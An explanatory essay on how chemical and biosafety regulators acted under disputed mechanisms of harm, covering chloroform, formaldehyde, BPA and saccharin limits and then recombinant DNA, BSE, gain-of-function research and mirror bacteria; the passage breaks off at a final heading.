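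Regulators start both calculations from a "point of departure", a dose near the bottom of the range that the studies cover. Call it $d_0$, and call the extra cancer risk at that dose $R_0$. The linear model gives the risk at a lower dose $d$ as

$$R(d) = R_0 \times \frac{d}{d_0}$$

The threshold model gives an acceptable dose rather than a risk figure. That dose is $d_0/U$, where $U$ combines safety factors for the differences between animals and people and among people. Suppose 10 milligrams a day causes tumours in a tenth of rats, and people take in a thousandth of a milligram a day. Under the straight-line model, their risk is one in 100,000. Under the threshold model with a safety factor of 1,000, up to a hundredth of a milligram a day is acceptable, so their intake is well within the limit.

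The EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) call for straight-line extrapolation in three situations, as California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) reminded the EPA. The first is when the chemical reacts with DNA and causes mutations directly. The second is when people's existing exposure is already close to the doses at which the early steps towards cancer begin, so any addition raises their risk. The third is when the evidence cannot establish the mode of action and a straight line is scientifically plausible. Only the third is a true default, and the guidelines justify it on the basis that it generally protects health.

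The EPA's guidelines assume by default that risk rises in a straight line with dose, so a manufacturer who wants the agency to accept a threshold has to establish a mechanism for it. This default risks overstating the danger at low doses rather than understating it. However, the guidelines do not bind the EPA, which may depart from them when it judges that new science or a new policy warrants it.

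### Chloroform in drinking water

Chlorine kills germs in tap water, but it also reacts with organic matter to form chloroform, which gives rodents tumours. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to set a goal for each contaminant at a level it expects to cause no harm, with a margin of safety, and then to set an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. In 1994 the EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data suggesting a safe threshold.

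By 1998 the EPA had the data on chloroform. An expert panel concluded that the chemical causes tumours by killing cells, whose replacements then multiply, and that low doses were unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA agreed, although it acknowledged that nobody had established the precise mechanism. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion for cancer, with a thousandfold safety margin, and lowered this to 300 because smaller doses can damage the liver. In December 1998 it nevertheless set the goal at zero. It said the science behind the threshold was well founded, but it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before abandoning a long-held policy.

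The goal was not itself enforceable, but it could determine how thoroughly companies had to clean up polluted land. At a waste site in California, the EPA had used the straight-line model to set a target of 6 parts per billion, which it equated to a cancer risk of one in a million. Under the same model, 300 parts per billion carries a risk of one in 20,000, but if there is a threshold, that concentration carries no risk.

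The chlorine industry sued, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. The Safe Drinking Water Act required the EPA to use the best available science, and the agency had openly overridden its own reading of that science. The EPA argued that a non-zero goal for a carcinogen would set a precedent. Judge Stephen Williams replied that this was "a change in result, not in policy", since the agency's guidelines already allowed exceptions to its default assumption that carcinogens have no safe dose. The court also ruled that the EPA could not wait for its advisers, because later evidence may always contradict what is known today. In 2006 the agency set a goal of 70 parts per billion, after deciding that drinking water accounts for less of people's total exposure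 than it had assumed.

Knowing the kind of mechanism was enough to displace the default, even without the details. But by the time of the ruling, little was still in dispute. The companies accepted the straight line as a default, and the EPA had already conceded that chloroform did not fit it. The court therefore never had to decide how strong the evidence for a threshold must be when competent scientists still reject the threshold.

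### Two routes to nasal cancer

They still disagree about formaldehyde, a pungent gas that manufacturers use in wood glues, plastics and many other products. American companies make or import between 1 and 5 billion pounds of it a year. Burning fuel and decaying leaves also release it, and the human body produces it.

In a large industry-sponsored study published in 1983, nearly half the rats that breathed formaldehyde at 14.3 parts per million (ppm) developed cancer of the nose, compared with about 1 percent at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm. If risk were proportional to dose, the result at 14.3 ppm would imply tumours in nearly a fifth of the rats at 5.6 ppm. Something clearly changes between those two doses, but risk could still rise slowly and in a straight line at low doses, where too few rats would develop tumours for anyone to notice.

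Toxicologists have described two routes to these tumours:

- Above a certain concentration, the gas kills cells in the lining of the nose. The survivors divide quickly to repair the damage, and mutations accumulate as they do. This is chloroform's mode of action, and it implies a threshold.
- Formaldehyde reacts directly with DNA and can bind it to nearby proteins. If the cell repairs this badly, a mutation remains. In principle this could happen at any concentration.

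Few experts deny the first route, but they dispute whether the second adds anything at the low concentrations people usually breathe. They therefore disagree about whether a mechanism operates in this case. The US National Toxicology Program concluded in 2021 that several modes of action were probably involved, citing genetic damage in the nasal tissue of exposed people. Health Canada concluded in 2005 that the cancers seem to follow from cell death and regrowth, so the risk is negligible at levels too low to irritate. The World Health Organization (WHO) also chose a threshold in its 2010 guidelines for indoor air.

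The body makes its own formaldehyde, and this fact can support either side. A trace from outside adds little to what is already there, so it may add little risk. But if natural formaldehyde already causes a few mutations, a little more could cause a few more. This is the second situation in the EPA's guidelines, and it supports assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk.

### How could an inhaled gas cause leukaemia?

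In 2009, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute reported that the longer embalmers had worked with formaldehyde, the more likely they were to die of myeloid leukaemia. It is hard to explain how formaldehyde could produce this association, because leukaemia begins in the bone marrow and formaldehyde is so reactive that most of what people inhale never gets past the nose and throat.

In 2010 Kun Lu, James Swenberg and colleagues tested the most obvious way formaldehyde could cause leukaemia, which is by reaching the bone marrow. They exposed rats to formaldehyde labelled with heavy isotopes of carbon and hydrogen, to distinguish it from the formaldehyde that rats make themselves. They found the labelled formaldehyde attached to DNA in the nose, but in the marrow they found only DNA damage from the rats' own formaldehyde. If the chemical has to reach the marrow to cause leukaemia, this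 is strong evidence against the link.

Luoping Zhang, Martyn Smith and colleagues had suggested two ways round the difficulty. Formaldehyde might damage blood stem cells as they circulate through vessels in the nose, before they return to the marrow. It might also damage stem cells that live in the lining of the nose. In 2010 they compared 43 Chinese factory workers exposed to formaldehyde with 51 who were not. The exposed group had lower blood counts, and their blood cells, when grown in the laboratory, showed chromosome changes typical of leukaemia. Critics replied that the changes were not correlated with how much formaldehyde each worker had breathed, and that they might have arisen in the culture dish.

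The EPA and the chemical industry weigh the missing mechanism very differently. The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses chemicals for the whole agency, finished its review of formaldehyde in August 2024. According to OEHHA, IRIS concluded that the evidence from exposed people demonstrates that formaldehyde causes myeloid leukaemia and cancers of the upper throat and the sinuses, even though the mode of action for leukaemia was not established. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, maintains in *EPA's TSCA Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* that the weight of the evidence shows that formaldehyde does not cause leukaemia.

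Austin Bradford Hill's advice about causation gives some support to both IRIS and the industry. He did not require a mechanism, which favours IRIS. But he did want a causal claim to fit the known facts, which favours the industry because the labelled-formaldehyde experiment rules out one possible route. The experiment does not rule out other routes, so it does not justify the industry's flat denial. The dispute affected regulation less than might be expected because IRIS based its estimate of cancer risk on throat cancer alone.

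### One limit for every effect

IRIS applied the default, extrapolating in a straight line from cancer deaths among industrial workers to the risk at lower exposures. The EPA's chemicals office used the slope of that line in its final evaluation of formaldehyde, issued around the start of 2025. The office found an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers, mostly from short exposures and skin contact, with cancer as a further reason for workers.

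Eleven months later, under a new administration, the same office proposed to drop the straight line. The EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) applied a single concentration of 0.3 ppm to all inhaled exposures, from fifteen minutes to a working life, and to all effects, including cancer. The figure came from experiments in which volunteers breathed formaldehyde and reported stinging eyes and noses. The EPA still accepts that high exposures over long periods can cause cancer. But it reasons that irritation begins at lower concentrations than the cell damage that leads to tumours, so a limit that prevents irritation will also prevent cancer and no separate estimate of cancer risk is needed.

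Most of this reasoning came from outside advisers. The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals reviewed an earlier draft in 2024, and many of its members thought that the evidence for the cell-killing route was overwhelming and that protecting against it would protect against any other. The committee also reported that inhaled formaldehyde does not travel in appreciable amounts beyond the tissue it first touches. If correct, this removes leukaemia from consideration. The committee noted that formaldehyde does not accumulate in the body or follow Haber's law (that harm depends on concentration multiplied by time), so it thought a result from a few hours in a test chamber might apply to exposures lasting years. A second panel, the Human Studies Review Board, suggested that the EPA treat the irritation level as a lower bound for other harms.

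Irritation can serve as a proxy for cancer only if exposures below some threshold cause no cancer. If each day's exposure instead carries a small chance of a mutation, the risk adds up over the years, even in people whose eyes never sting. Breathing 0.3 ppm for a lifetime would add a cancer risk of a few in a thousand under the IRIS slope and none under the threshold model.

OEHHA objected to the draft in January 2026, mainly over the default approach. Under the guidelines, a threshold approach generally should not be used where the mode of action "has not been ascertained", and the EPA's advisers had not agreed on one. A minority of the committee accepted that mutations contribute to throat cancer. A National Academies panel that reviewed the IRIS draft in 2023 had endorsed the way IRIS weighed the evidence for both routes. The EPA answers that this panel checked the method and did not carry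 out its own hazard assessment, as the panel's chair wrote at the time. That is a fair reason to give the panel's endorsement less weight, but the committee was still divided, so the mechanism was not established. OEHHA therefore has the better argument on the wording of the guidelines. The EPA also did not take the guidelines' compromise of presenting results from both models when each has significant biological support and scientists agree on neither.

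OEHHA also objected to the 0.3 ppm figure. The EPA had removed the last safety factor for differences between people, partly because one study's volunteers included people classed as hypersensitive. But the researchers had tested their sensitivity with carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. The WHO, whose threshold the EPA cites in support, had used two of the same studies and still applied a safety factor of five.

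| Formaldehyde in air (ppm) | What happens or applies at this level |
|---|---|
| 0.065 | Above this, a 2013 study found more nose and throat irritation in adults and children |
| 0.08 | WHO guideline for indoor air |
| 0.17 | EPA's level for short exposures in its final evaluation (0.5 divided by a safety factor of 3) |
| 0.24 | Volunteers in a 1983 experiment reported discomfort, but only after two hours |
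| 0.3 | EPA's proposed level for all exposures and effects |
| 1 | Long-term exposure does not make cells in rats' noses divide faster |
| 2 | Cells in rats' noses divide faster |
| 5.6 | About 1 percent of rats develop nasal cancer |

The discomfort at 0.24 ppm is a problem for the draft, because the EPA wrote that its four volunteer studies showed no effects at a constant 0.5 ppm or below, yet its own summary of the 1983 experiment includes that discomfort. The two-hour delay also suggests that duration matters at least somewhat for irritation. So even a regulator who is sure of the threshold could reasonably choose a limit much lower than 0.3 ppm, as the WHO did.

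Independent scientists also opposed the draft. In UCSF PRHE's *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians* (2026), submitted by a research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, they declared no financial interest in the matter and objected to the removal of the cancer estimate. The environmental campaign group NRDC argues in *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) that former industry lobbyists and lawyers now run the EPA's chemicals policy and are using formaldehyde as a precedent for other carcinogens, such as hexavalent chromium. The change of administration plainly mattered, since the scientific evidence hardly changed between the two documents. But Health Canada and the WHO had adopted the threshold years earlier, so neither the industry nor this administration invented it.

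The EPA has not said whether it will make the draft final. Comments closed on 2 February 2026. In July the agency convened a panel of small businesses to discuss a rule to control the risks, but by late September its *SBAR Panel* page listed neither a completion date for the panel nor a proposed rule. Dropping the default would have a modest immediate effect. Inhalation would no longer count as an unreasonable risk to workers in five uses, including recycling and laboratory work, but the risks from skin contact and the overall finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk would remain. The larger effect would be on future limits. If the EPA aimed for 0.3 ppm, it would have no reason to push exposure lower, whereas if risk follows a straight line, every further reduction prevents some cancers.

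### Bisphenol A and the meaning of harm

In 2023, two European agencies arrived at intake limits for bisphenol A (BPA) that were a thousand times apart. BPA is an ingredient of polycarbonate plastic and of the epoxy linings in food cans, and traces of it pass into food. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. A tolerable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In April 2023 EFSA cut the figure to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the new figure and proposed 200 nanograms.

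EFSA's figure came from a 2016 experiment in which pregnant and nursing mice drank water containing BPA. Their offspring had a larger proportion of T helper 17 (Th17) cells in the spleen. These immune cells release substances that promote inflammation. EFSA estimated the dose that would raise their proportion by 40 percent, took the cautious end of the estimate, and arrived at about 530 nanograms per kilogram a day. People clear BPA from the body more slowly than mice do, so EFSA converted this to a human dose of 8.2 nanograms. It then divided by 50:

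$$\frac{8.2}{2.5 \times 10 \times 2} \approx 0.16$$

which it rounded up to 0.2. The factor of 2.5 allows for remaining differences between mice and people, and the factor of 10 for differences among people. EFSA added the factor of 2 because it judged it more likely than not, with a probability of 57 to 73 percent, that BPA has some other effect at even lower doses.

BfR objected to how EFSA interpreted the cell counts, not to the counts themselves. It argued that a rise in Th17 cells is not a disease, and that nobody had shown that a rise of this size makes mice ill, let alone people. It also thought a single mouse study too weak a basis for the limit. The European Medicines Agency likewise found no demonstrated causal link between the cells and illness. EFSA replied that Th17 cells have much the same role in people as in mice and are involved in asthma and autoimmune diseases, so a lasting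 increase is a plausible early step towards harm. As EU law requires in such disagreements, the agencies published a joint account of their differences, but neither side changed its position.

BfR also thought BPA could be harmful, but it based its own limit on damage to sperm in rats, which both agencies accept as a harm. The agencies therefore disagreed about how far along the chain from exposure to illness a change must be before a regulator calls it a harm, and about whether the rest of the chain exists in people. A study showing whether the same increase causes asthma would be decisive for both agencies.

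EFSA filled the gap in the evidence with two default assumptions that toxicologists commonly use. It assumed that an effect in animals is relevant to people unless evidence shows otherwise, and it treated an early change that could lead to disease as the disease itself. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but together they put the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that the effect in animals leads to disease in people. BfR accepted the first assumption for rat sperm but in effect rejected the second.

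The choice between the two limits determined what kind of law was possible. EU rules on food packaging conventionally assume that a person weighs 60 kilograms and eats a kilogram of packaged food a day. On that assumption, BfR's limit would allow 12 micrograms of BPA per kilogram of food, which laboratories can measure. EFSA's would allow 0.012 micrograms per kilogram, about an eightieth of the 1 microgram per kilogram that the EU's rules treat as the limit of detection. Regulators could not enforce a limit that laboratories cannot detect, so accepting EFSA's figure favoured a ban.

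The European Commission followed EFSA, its adviser on food safety, which had found that average BPA intake was 100 to 1,000 times the new limit in every age group. In December 2024 the Commission adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, including can linings, plastic bottles and kitchenware. It gave manufacturers until July 2026 to comply for most products, and until January 2028 for some cans, such as those for fruit, vegetables and fish. It exempted a few uses that lacked good substitutes, such as the linings of very large tanks.

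BfR's limit would probably still have led to changes. The latest available exposure estimates, from 2015, put daily intake at nearly 400 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for heavily exposed adults and more than twice that for some small children, so both groups would have exceeded the limit. BfR asked for newer data before it would judge the risk. With BfR's limit, however, the Commission could have considered strictly limiting how much BPA may pass into food, instead of a ban.

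### Saccharin and the rat bladder

It can take a long time to show that an animal finding does not apply to people. In 1977 Canadian government scientists reported that male rats developed bladder tumours when saccharin, an artificial sweetener, made up 5 percent of their diet from before birth. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to consume as much. The US Food and Drug Administration had little choice but to propose a ban. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, prohibits, at any dose, any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Unlike the EPA's straight-line default, the clause has no provision for evidence about the mode of action.

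Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener then on the American market, and the public protested the ban. By the end of that year, Congress had suspended it, ordered more research, and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals.

Over the next two decades, Samuel Cohen and other researchers worked out what happened in the rats. Saccharin does not react with DNA. Rat urine is very concentrated and, especially in males, rich in protein. When a rat eats enormous amounts of sodium saccharin, its urine becomes less acidic, and calcium phosphate forms tiny solid particles in it. These injure the bladder lining, which then grows back, and after enough of these cycles tumours appear.

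The researchers tested this account by interfering with individual steps. When they fed rats ammonium chloride, which keeps urine acidic, the particles did not form and the bladder lining stayed healthy. Sodium ascorbate, a form of vitamin C, promoted bladder tumours in rats at similarly huge doses, so the effect was not unique to saccharin. Human urine is more dilute than rat urine and contains far less protein, and monkeys that ate saccharin for up to 24 years developed neither the particles nor the tumours. Large studies of people with bladder cancer found no clear overall link to sweeteners.

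In 1997 a panel advising the US National Toxicology Program voted four to three to keep saccharin on the government's list of suspected carcinogens, partly because some members still worried about findings in subgroups of heavy users. In 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that the mechanism seen in rats does not apply to people, and withdrew its classification of saccharin as a possible human carcinogen. The US programme removed saccharin from its list in 2000, and Congress repealed the warning label that December.

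The saccharin dispute was about whether a mechanism seen in rats also existed in people. Under the Delaney Clause as written, saccharin would have been banned in 1977, and no finding about rat urine could have lifted the ban without a change in the law. It stayed on sale because it was popular, long before anyone could explain the tumours. The formaldehyde dispute is harder to settle this way. Saccharin's defenders had to show that one step of the mechanism was missing in people, and they could look for that step directly in urine. To show that formaldehyde causes no mutations at low doses, scientists would have to rule out an effect too small for any feasible animal study to detect.

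## How have biosafety regulators acted when the mechanism was disputed?

Regulators of biological hazards have responded to doubt by restricting which experiments scientists may do, what kind of laboratory they may use, and which parts of an animal people may eat. They usually can't respond by lowering a permitted dose, as chemical regulators often can, because an organism that escapes may multiply.

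### Tumour-virus genes in gut bacteria

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys, but Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reports that it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and turned human cells cancerous in the test tube. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory led the colleagues who objected.

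For the experiment to cause cancer, the bacteria would have to escape, survive in a person's gut, keep the viral genes, and pass them to human cells in a working form. Nobody had seen the later steps happen or could rule them out. Berg postponed the experiment. But in 1973 the laboratories of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign genes, which meant that many other laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

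In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off from giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses, including tumour-causing viruses. They acknowledged that the danger was potential and that nobody had demonstrated it. The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists appear to have kept to it.

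About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who disputes the meeting's reputation as a model of scientific self-government and calls it "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants only began to settle on guidelines after lawyers brought up liability.

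Scientists at the Asilomar conference recommended precautions for recombinant DNA research without agreeing on whether the suspected mechanism of harm was real. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants differed about the risks, though few thought the methods entirely free of them. The statement let most work resume, with containment matched to the estimated danger, and ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. It also recommended working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This was a clever response to the dispute, because bacteria that die on escape can't complete the later steps toward causing harm, whether or not those steps are possible.

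The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room with good working habits, to P4, a sealed unit with airlocks and filtered air. It also graded the bacteria. EK1 meant K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been grown in laboratories for decades. EK2 meant a version weakened so that no more than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people. Experiments with whole tumour viruses generally needed a P4 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. The guidelines were binding only on researchers funded by the NIH, though other agencies and many companies followed them voluntarily.

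### Testing the worst case

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH then led a direct test of the feared mechanism. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents but is not known to harm people. Mice catch it very easily and produce antibodies, so a blood test would reveal even a rare infection. The team put the complete viral genome into weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected others with bacteria or purified DNA. If a whole virus could not get out of the bacteria and infect its natural host, a stray cancer gene seemed much less likely to infect a person.

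The mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Mice injected with purified DNA containing one copy of the viral genome did not become infected either, although the same viral DNA became infectious again once the researchers cut it out. A bacterial virus carrying two copies end to end infected some injected mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Some of the material caused tumours in newborn hamsters. The team concluded that putting viral DNA into K-12 made the DNA many orders of magnitude less dangerous than the virus it came from.

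The historian Susan Wright objects that the organisers softened the test for political reasons. Grist quotes a planning meeting transcript she examined, in which one scientist conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but thought it was the wrong direction politically. Another remarked, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Her criticism matters because tests on crippled bacteria reveal little about hardier ones, but it is a weaker objection to the NIH's decision, which mainly concerned K-12. Grist also reports that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but *Science* published the team's hamster tests in September 1979. If, as Grist says, the NIH told a press conference that this kind of research was "perfectly safe", it overstated the case for safety.

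The NIH could hardly have relaxed its rules if mice had caught polyoma by swallowing the bacteria. But it made its first major revision in December 1978, before the main polyoma papers came out the following March. By then, specialists in gut infections had concluded at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that foreign genes would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because it lacked too many of the traits it would need. Volunteers who swallowed K-12 had also got rid of it within days. In January 1980 the NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

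James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it, and came to think the restrictions were an expensive response to an imaginary danger. Nobody is known to have fallen ill in the way Pollack feared. Berg thought the process had worked, because scientists' openness won public trust and allowed the research to continue. Watson's argument relies on hindsight, since in 1974 nobody had asked gut specialists how weak K-12 was. But the safety record doesn't show that the precautions were needed either, because it would look the same if there had never been any danger. The best argument for the process is that the NIH paid for tests and loosened its rules within four years, which regulators seldom do.

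### BSE and the comparison with scrapie

In 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a new brain disease in cattle that spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. Scientists disagreed about what the infectious agent was. The agent of scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, survived heat and radiation that destroy genetic material. The American neurologist Stanley Prusiner had therefore proposed in 1982 that such diseases come from a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. Others thought the agent must contain some genetic material, because scrapie has distinct strains that keep their characteristics when they pass from animal to animal.

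Neither theory showed whether BSE could infect people, so officials relied on a comparison with scrapie. *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, in Times Higher Education, explains that people had lived alongside scrapie for 200 years without catching it, and scientists inferred that BSE would probably be harmless to people too. This was reasonable only if BSE behaved like scrapie. A government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated that the risk was remote much more often than they repeated the warning.

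The government nevertheless took precautions against a mechanism it thought unlikely. It banned feed containing cattle and sheep remains in July 1988, and that August it began slaughtering sick cattle and destroying their carcasses. In November 1989 it banned the brain, spinal cord and several other organs from human food in England and Wales. In 1990 it set up a unit in Edinburgh to watch for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human disease of the same family.

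In May 1990 a pet cat died of a spongiform brain disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so this was evidence that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. It should have raised estimates of the danger to people, though it was far from proof. But officials continued to say that beef was safe. That same month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

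Stephen Churchill, aged 19, died in May 1995, the first victim of what doctors later named variant CJD. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that the CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh had found ten such cases, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef, and the EU's court upheld the ban. Experiments in mice later showed that the agent from the patients behaved just like the agent from cattle. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

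An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. The Independent quotes the inquiry's view that most of those handling the response sincerely believed that BSE was no threat to human health. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) says that officials did not conceal the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie, but never told the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports the inquiry's conclusion that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake, driven by a preoccupation with preventing alarm.

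The inquiry judged most of the precautions sensible, but some came late and some were badly enforced. Reassurances that beef was safe contributed to this. Beef was supposed to be safe because slaughterhouses removed the dangerous organs, but Lord Phillips complained, in remarks reported by The Independent, that the public did not always hear that reason. Many of the workers who had to remove the organs did not hear it either. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed as fit to eat. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard for years that beef is safe has little reason to take care over a messy and apparently pointless job.

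The evidence the government sought did change its decision in 1996. But the Edinburgh unit could detect harm only after people had fallen ill, and the disease takes years to develop, so by then millions had eaten infected beef. The cat's illness was earlier but weaker evidence, and the government could have used it to tighten enforcement and change what it told the public. Ministers had some reason to fear an overreaction, since a frank warning in 1990 might have ruined farmers even if beef had turned out to be safe. The market collapsed anyway, and people stopped believing official statements about food.

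### Gain-of-function research

Experts can also agree on the mechanism but disagree about how often it will operate. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities to study them. In 2011 two teams announced that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Experts agreed that such work could cause a disaster if a laboratory worker caught the virus and passed it on.

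Estimates of how likely this was differed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, allowed for his laboratory's extra precautions and estimated less than once in 33 billion years. The disagreement is largely about which accident records to count and how much the precautions help, rather than about mechanism, so better records could in principle narrow it.

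The US government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind in October 2014 and commissioned a risk assessment. It resumed funding in December 2017, with an extra layer of review. The assessment could therefore have influenced that decision, though poor records of laboratory accidents made its estimates uncertain.

A stricter policy followed in July 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the government now refuses to fund seven categories of experiment and an independent board will check borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could be too loose or too strict. A footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) extends the funding ban to a kind of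 organism that nobody has yet made.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and the change would have to happen all at once, but scientists might eventually build one. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, think this could happen in ten to thirty years.

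For years biologists regarded the idea as an exciting project, and the US National Science Foundation funded early work on it. Then in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, argued in *Science* that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out a chain with four main steps:

- The bacteria find enough food. Some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on those alone.
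- They get into bodies. Bacteria regularly slip through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally destroys them.
- The immune system fails to stop them. Many of its sensors recognise invaders by fitting against their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit.
- They persist outdoors. The viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them.

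If all four steps hold, the bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including people. The scientists call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Experiments support part of the third step by showing that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system needs for much of its antibody response. But nobody has exposed an animal to a mirror cell. Most of the chain is a prediction from known biology, like the fear about SV40 in 1971.

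### The scientific objections

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, disputes the first and last steps. He said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Adamala and colleagues accept that the bacteria would struggle to use much of the food around them, but think that freedom from predators could make up for this and that engineering could help them feed. Neither side has measured whether these advantages would outweigh the difficulty of feeding.

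Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, claims that mirror bacteria could barely power themselves. Cells make their fuel with a rotating enzyme driven by protons flowing through it, and he argues that a reversed enzyme would destroy fuel instead of making it. This is almost certainly wrong. The mirror enzyme would turn the other way, but the parts that make fuel would be reversed too, so it would make mirror fuel for a mirror cell.

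His argument about immunity is better, because some defences do not depend on handedness. One blood protein, for example, attaches to simple chemical groups found on almost any microbe, and ordinary bacteria survive it only by using molecules whose mirror-image versions would not fit. Slides from a National Academies workshop also list several defences that should still work against mirror life, though perhaps more slowly. *Microbial Primer*, a review published in October 2026, accepts that some of these would remain active but says it is unclear what would make the body produce enough of them if its sensors never detected the microbe.

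Antibodies are the other possible defense, because the body can make them against nearly any shape. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the anthrax bacterium has a coat of mirror-image amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this coat produced antibodies against it. They still think relying on this kind of response is unwise, because it doesn't involve the helper cells that normally strengthen antibody production. In *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (2026), a conference talk, Stamper reported that most older studies found weak or no responses to mirror proteins, and that contamination with ordinary amino acids may explain some of the exceptions. At the same session, Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system*, described preliminary work in which mice did make antibodies to mirror fragments attached to other molecules,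 though nobody has shown that such antibodies would protect the mice.

These objections make it less likely that the immune system would be completely unable to detect mirror bacteria. They don't show that it would stop an infection, and a partial response might protect some species but not others.

### Evidence that could change the decision

Adamala and colleagues say that compelling evidence of safety would change their minds, and they ask for tests that use mirror molecules without making a cell. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants proposed similar tests, such as exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to agreed mirror components. James Smith, a workshop speaker and co-author of the *Science* article, also wanted research to pause at clear milestones while experts reviewed the risks.

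Such tests could strengthen or weaken the case, but they probably can't settle it. A strong immune response to a few mirror proteins in mice would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show what a whole living mirror cell would do in a wheat plant or a frog. The decisive experiment would be to build the organism, which the restrictions are meant to prevent. Rowe and Martin had an easier task because they could use polyoma, a real virus, as a stand-in for the feared one without endangering people.

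The interests of the people raising the alarm also matter. Kate Adamala and the cell biologist John Glass had something to lose, because they turned against work on which they had built their own research. But Ornes reports that the charity now called Coefficient Giving, which had been looking for catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. That fund requested the National Academies workshop and sponsored the session at which Stamper and Wang spoke. None of this makes the findings wrong, but it would help if sceptics had money for their own experiments.

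### Restrictions in late 2026

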